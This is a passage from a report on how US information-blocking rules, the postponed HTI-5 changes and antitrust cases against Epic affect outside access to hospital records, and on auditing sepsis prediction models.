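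Even then, the hospital might not get the alert it wants. Epic could offer a link to the start-up's own screen instead of a pop-up in the patient's chart, and the manner exception might protect that offer. If Epic's own model used a pop-up, the hospital could argue that the difference was discriminatory, but the outcome is hard to predict. While the dispute lasted, nurses would have to open another screen to find the warning.

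An auditor needs records of past scores and outcomes, not live data or a place to display alerts. The hospital usually holds those records, so the hospital, not the vendor, is the auditor's main obstacle. Privacy law allows a hospital to share identifiable records for research if patients agree or a review board waives consent, but doesn't require it to. Refusing could violate the information-blocking ban only if the hospital knew that refusing was unreasonable. A hospital that said it had no analyst to prepare the files would probably not be in violation.

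An auditor who asks for de-identified records to protect patients' privacy has an even weaker claim, because de-identified data don't count as electronic health information and so the ban doesn't cover them.

| What someone wants | Who has the best claim | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live vital signs and laboratory results | The hospital, or the start-up with its approval | Strong, subject to reasonable fees and technical limits |
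| Scores written into the record | The hospital | Moderate |
| A pop-up alert like the vendor's own | The hospital | Uncertain |
| Past scores that staff could see | The hospital | Strong |
| Scores from a silent test | The hospital | Uncertain |
| Identifiable scores and outcomes for research | An auditor with patients' consent or a waiver | Weak against an unwilling hospital |
| Weights or the vendor's test report | Nobody | Very weak |

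*These are readings of the regulations, not court rulings.*

An auditor will therefore usually do better by persuading a hospital to cooperate than by filing a complaint. Certified software must let a hospital export all of its patients' electronic health information, with the vendor's help if necessary. That export should include any scores that count as part of the record, though the regulations don't clearly require the vendor to label each score with the version of the model that produced it.

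A company that loses access can't sue under the information-blocking ban, but may be able to use the ban in a state-law case. Real Time Medical Systems, which analyzes nursing home records to identify residents at risk, sued the EHR vendor PointClickCare for blocking automated access with image puzzles that Real Time's software could not solve. A federal court in Maryland ordered the vendor to stop, and an appeals court upheld the order in March 2025. The judges found that PointClickCare had probably not met any of the exceptions to the ban that it relied on.

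That case closely resembles the sepsis start-up's situation and shows that a court can restore access even when regulators have imposed no fines. But the order was preliminary and concerned reading data, and the courts did not decide whether a vendor must display another company's alerts.

### The changes ONC postponed

ONC's HTI-5 proposal of December 2025 would have strengthened the position of companies like the start-up. Although most of the proposal reduced the demands of certification, its changes to the information-blocking rules went the other way. King & Spalding describe five of them:

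| Proposed change | Likely effect on a third-party model |
|---|---|
| State that access, exchange and use include automated methods, such as bots and autonomous AI | A vendor would find it harder to justify blocking software that reads records automatically |
| Remove the condition on outsiders who want to modify data | The company could ask to store its scores without relying on the hospital to make the request |
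| Tighten or remove a condition that protects vendors after talks over other ways to share data fail | A vendor would have to try harder to reach an agreement |
| Deny the manner exception to vendors that impose take-it-or-leave-it contracts, non-market prices or unconscionable terms | A small company could challenge a contract it had no power to negotiate |
| Remove a special exception for data shared through TEFCA, the national framework for exchanging records | A vendor would have one less reason to refuse a direct connection |

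ONC argued that vendors and others were misusing some of these exceptions to withhold data. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the public could comment until February 27, 2026.

ONC adopted none of the five proposed changes in October. The proposal covered Part 171 of the health regulations, which contains the information-blocking rules, but the final rule amends only Parts 170 and 172. Vaidya describes this as a delay, so ONC could still adopt the changes later.

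ONC's web page on the rule, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, covers only certification and gives no reason for the delay. ONC may have held the changes back because they would have placed more limits on vendors, which did not suit a rule it presents as deregulatory. In *HTI-5*, a commentary on the proposal, healthapiguy wrote that a government can "shrink the checklist and still sharpen the stick." So far, ONC has cut certification requirements but has not finalized the added limits on vendors.

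Vendors still face limits on blocking AI during the delay. ONC has already warned in guidance that interfering with automated tools, including AI agents, could count as information blocking. But guidance is easier to challenge than a regulation, and the condition on modifying data remains in force. The delay therefore matters more to a company that wants to write scores into the record than to one that only needs to read it.

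### Antitrust cases against Epic

Antitrust law could apply to conduct that the information-blocking rules don't cover, such as pressure on hospitals to drop other suppliers. But to prove illegal monopolization, a plaintiff has to show that the company has monopoly power in a particular market and did more than offer a better product to get or keep it. Courts are also reluctant to make a company help its competitors.

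An antitrust case against Epic could depend on how the court defines the market. US courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half of a market. Epic supplies less than half of acute care hospitals, but those hospitals have more than half of all acute care beds, so whether the court counts hospitals or beds could matter. Plaintiffs can also propose a narrower market, such as large health systems, where Epic's share may be higher.

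Particle Health supplies medical records to other companies and competes with Epic in software that insurers use to review records in bulk. It sued Epic in a New York federal court in September 2024, alleging that Epic is using its control of hospital records to win this neighboring market, partly by putting up barriers for Particle's potential customers. Epic calls the suit baseless and says Particle obtained confidential patient records under false pretenses, which Particle denies (Godoy, 2026, *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say*).

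In September 2025, the judge dismissed some of Particle's claims but let its main monopolization claims continue. A judge assumes at that stage that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling was not a finding against Epic. The case doesn't concern clinical AI, but a win for Particle could help a company that later accuses Epic of using the same power to favor its own prediction models.

CureIS Healthcare makes software that helps health plans manage enrollment and payment data for government insurance programs. It sued Epic in federal court in California in May 2025, alleging that Epic blocked CureIS's access to data and pressed customers to replace CureIS products with Epic's under an "Epic-first" policy. Epic disputes the claims, which remain unproven.

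The phrase "Epic-first" also describes the way many hospitals now choose software. Epic has done nothing wrong if a hospital prefers its products because it wants fewer suppliers, but CureIS has a much better case if Epic enforces that preference by withholding data from other suppliers. Evidence about who made the decision at each hospital would therefore matter a great deal, including for AI products that hospitals have dropped.

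Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Epic in December 2025, accusing it of monopolizing the EHR market and restricting parents' access to their children's records (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). Texas claims that Epic uses restrictions and fees to keep health systems from using competitors. Epic denies this, saying that its software works with outside systems and that its customers control access to patient records. That defense is only partly convincing, because a hospital can approve only the connections that Epic's software supports. No court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true.

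On August 14, 2026, Godoy reported for Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law, was investigating Epic. Two unnamed sources said the agency had demanded information from other health technology companies about how Epic grants or withholds access to data. Epic said it does not engage in anticompetitive behavior, and the FTC declined to comment.

The FTC's investigation does not amount to an accusation, and the agency may close it without taking action. The investigation could still produce better evidence than the private lawsuits because the FTC can compare the experiences of many companies. For instance, the agency could check whether Epic delayed connections that hospitals had already approved, and whether the delays were longer for products that compete with Epic's own.

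### Does open access invite misuse?

Epic argues that easier access to records also helps people who want to misuse them. In January 2026, Epic and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, a health data network, and some of its clients. According to King & Spalding, the suit alleges that the defendants collected patients' records on a large scale by claiming to be treating them, then tried to make money from the records, including by finding potential clients for class-action lawyers.

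The alleged scheme relies on national exchange networks, which let a clinic request records for a patient it says it is treating, even if it has no direct relationship with the hospital that holds them. The exchange frameworks rely on companies like Health Gorilla to make sure their members' requests have a proper medical purpose, and don't vet each request themselves. If one of those companies is careless or dishonest, its members could collect records from hospitals across the country.

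The defendants deny Epic's allegations and call the suit part of a pattern of monopolistic behavior by the company. The suit has had mixed results so far. GuardDog Telehealth, one of the companies involved, admitted to improper record sharing, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. This admission is the best support for Epic's claim that misuse happens.

The claims against SelfRx, which helps people manage chronic conditions, ended differently. Epic had accused it of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. In June 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reported that Epic was dropping those claims and that SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. Someone may still have misused them, but the dismissal doesn't establish who. Neither outcome settles the allegations against Health Gorilla.

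Epic's argument is strongest for these national networks, where a hospital may have to trust a company it has never dealt with. It is much weaker for a sepsis model the hospital has chosen itself, because the hospital can check the model's developer, limit the data it receives, sign a privacy contract with it and cut off its access if something goes wrong. The same is true of an auditor working under a review board's approval. Misuse of the exchange networks is a good reason to check who is requesting records and why, but not to refuse a connection to a company the hospital knows and has approved.

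### Remedies that would help oversight

Reliable access to live data would help oversight most. With it, a hospital could run a third party's sepsis model silently alongside Epic's and compare them on the same patients, which published studies have rarely done. Because a silent comparison doesn't need pop-ups or permission to write to the record, it mostly relies on the kind of access that the information-blocking ban protects best. Regulators could therefore make such tests easier just by enforcing the current rules.

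A right to export every score, with its time and the model's version, would help auditors even more directly. It would also cover scores from silent tests, whose legal status is currently uncertain. ONC could write this right into its regulations, or Epic could agree to it in an antitrust settlement. Adopting the postponed HTI-5 changes would not be enough to establish it, because none of them specifically addresses scores.

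Lower fees, fairer contracts and better placement for outside alerts would mainly increase competition. Hospitals would have more models to choose from, and Epic would have more reason to improve its own. But a hospital that doesn't test Epic's model may not test a cheaper one either. With more suppliers, it would also have more models to check, probably without any additional analysts.

Forcing Epic to separate its AI business from its record software would go further. Separation would remove Epic's incentive to favor its own models, but the new AI company could keep the models' weights and test results just as secret. The new company might also lose some of the technical knowledge that makes vendor models easy to run, which would hurt small hospitals most.

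Other possible outcomes would barely affect clinical AI. A win for Particle on its own claims would help a company that serves insurers, and a ruling on parents' access to records would help families. An FTC case could uncover internal documents about how Epic treats competing AI products, but the agency usually keeps them confidential unless they become evidence in court.

A hospital that wants its sepsis model audited can ask its vendor for the stored scores and their timestamps without waiting for any of these cases to end. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can send ONC a specific complaint about information that the law probably covers.
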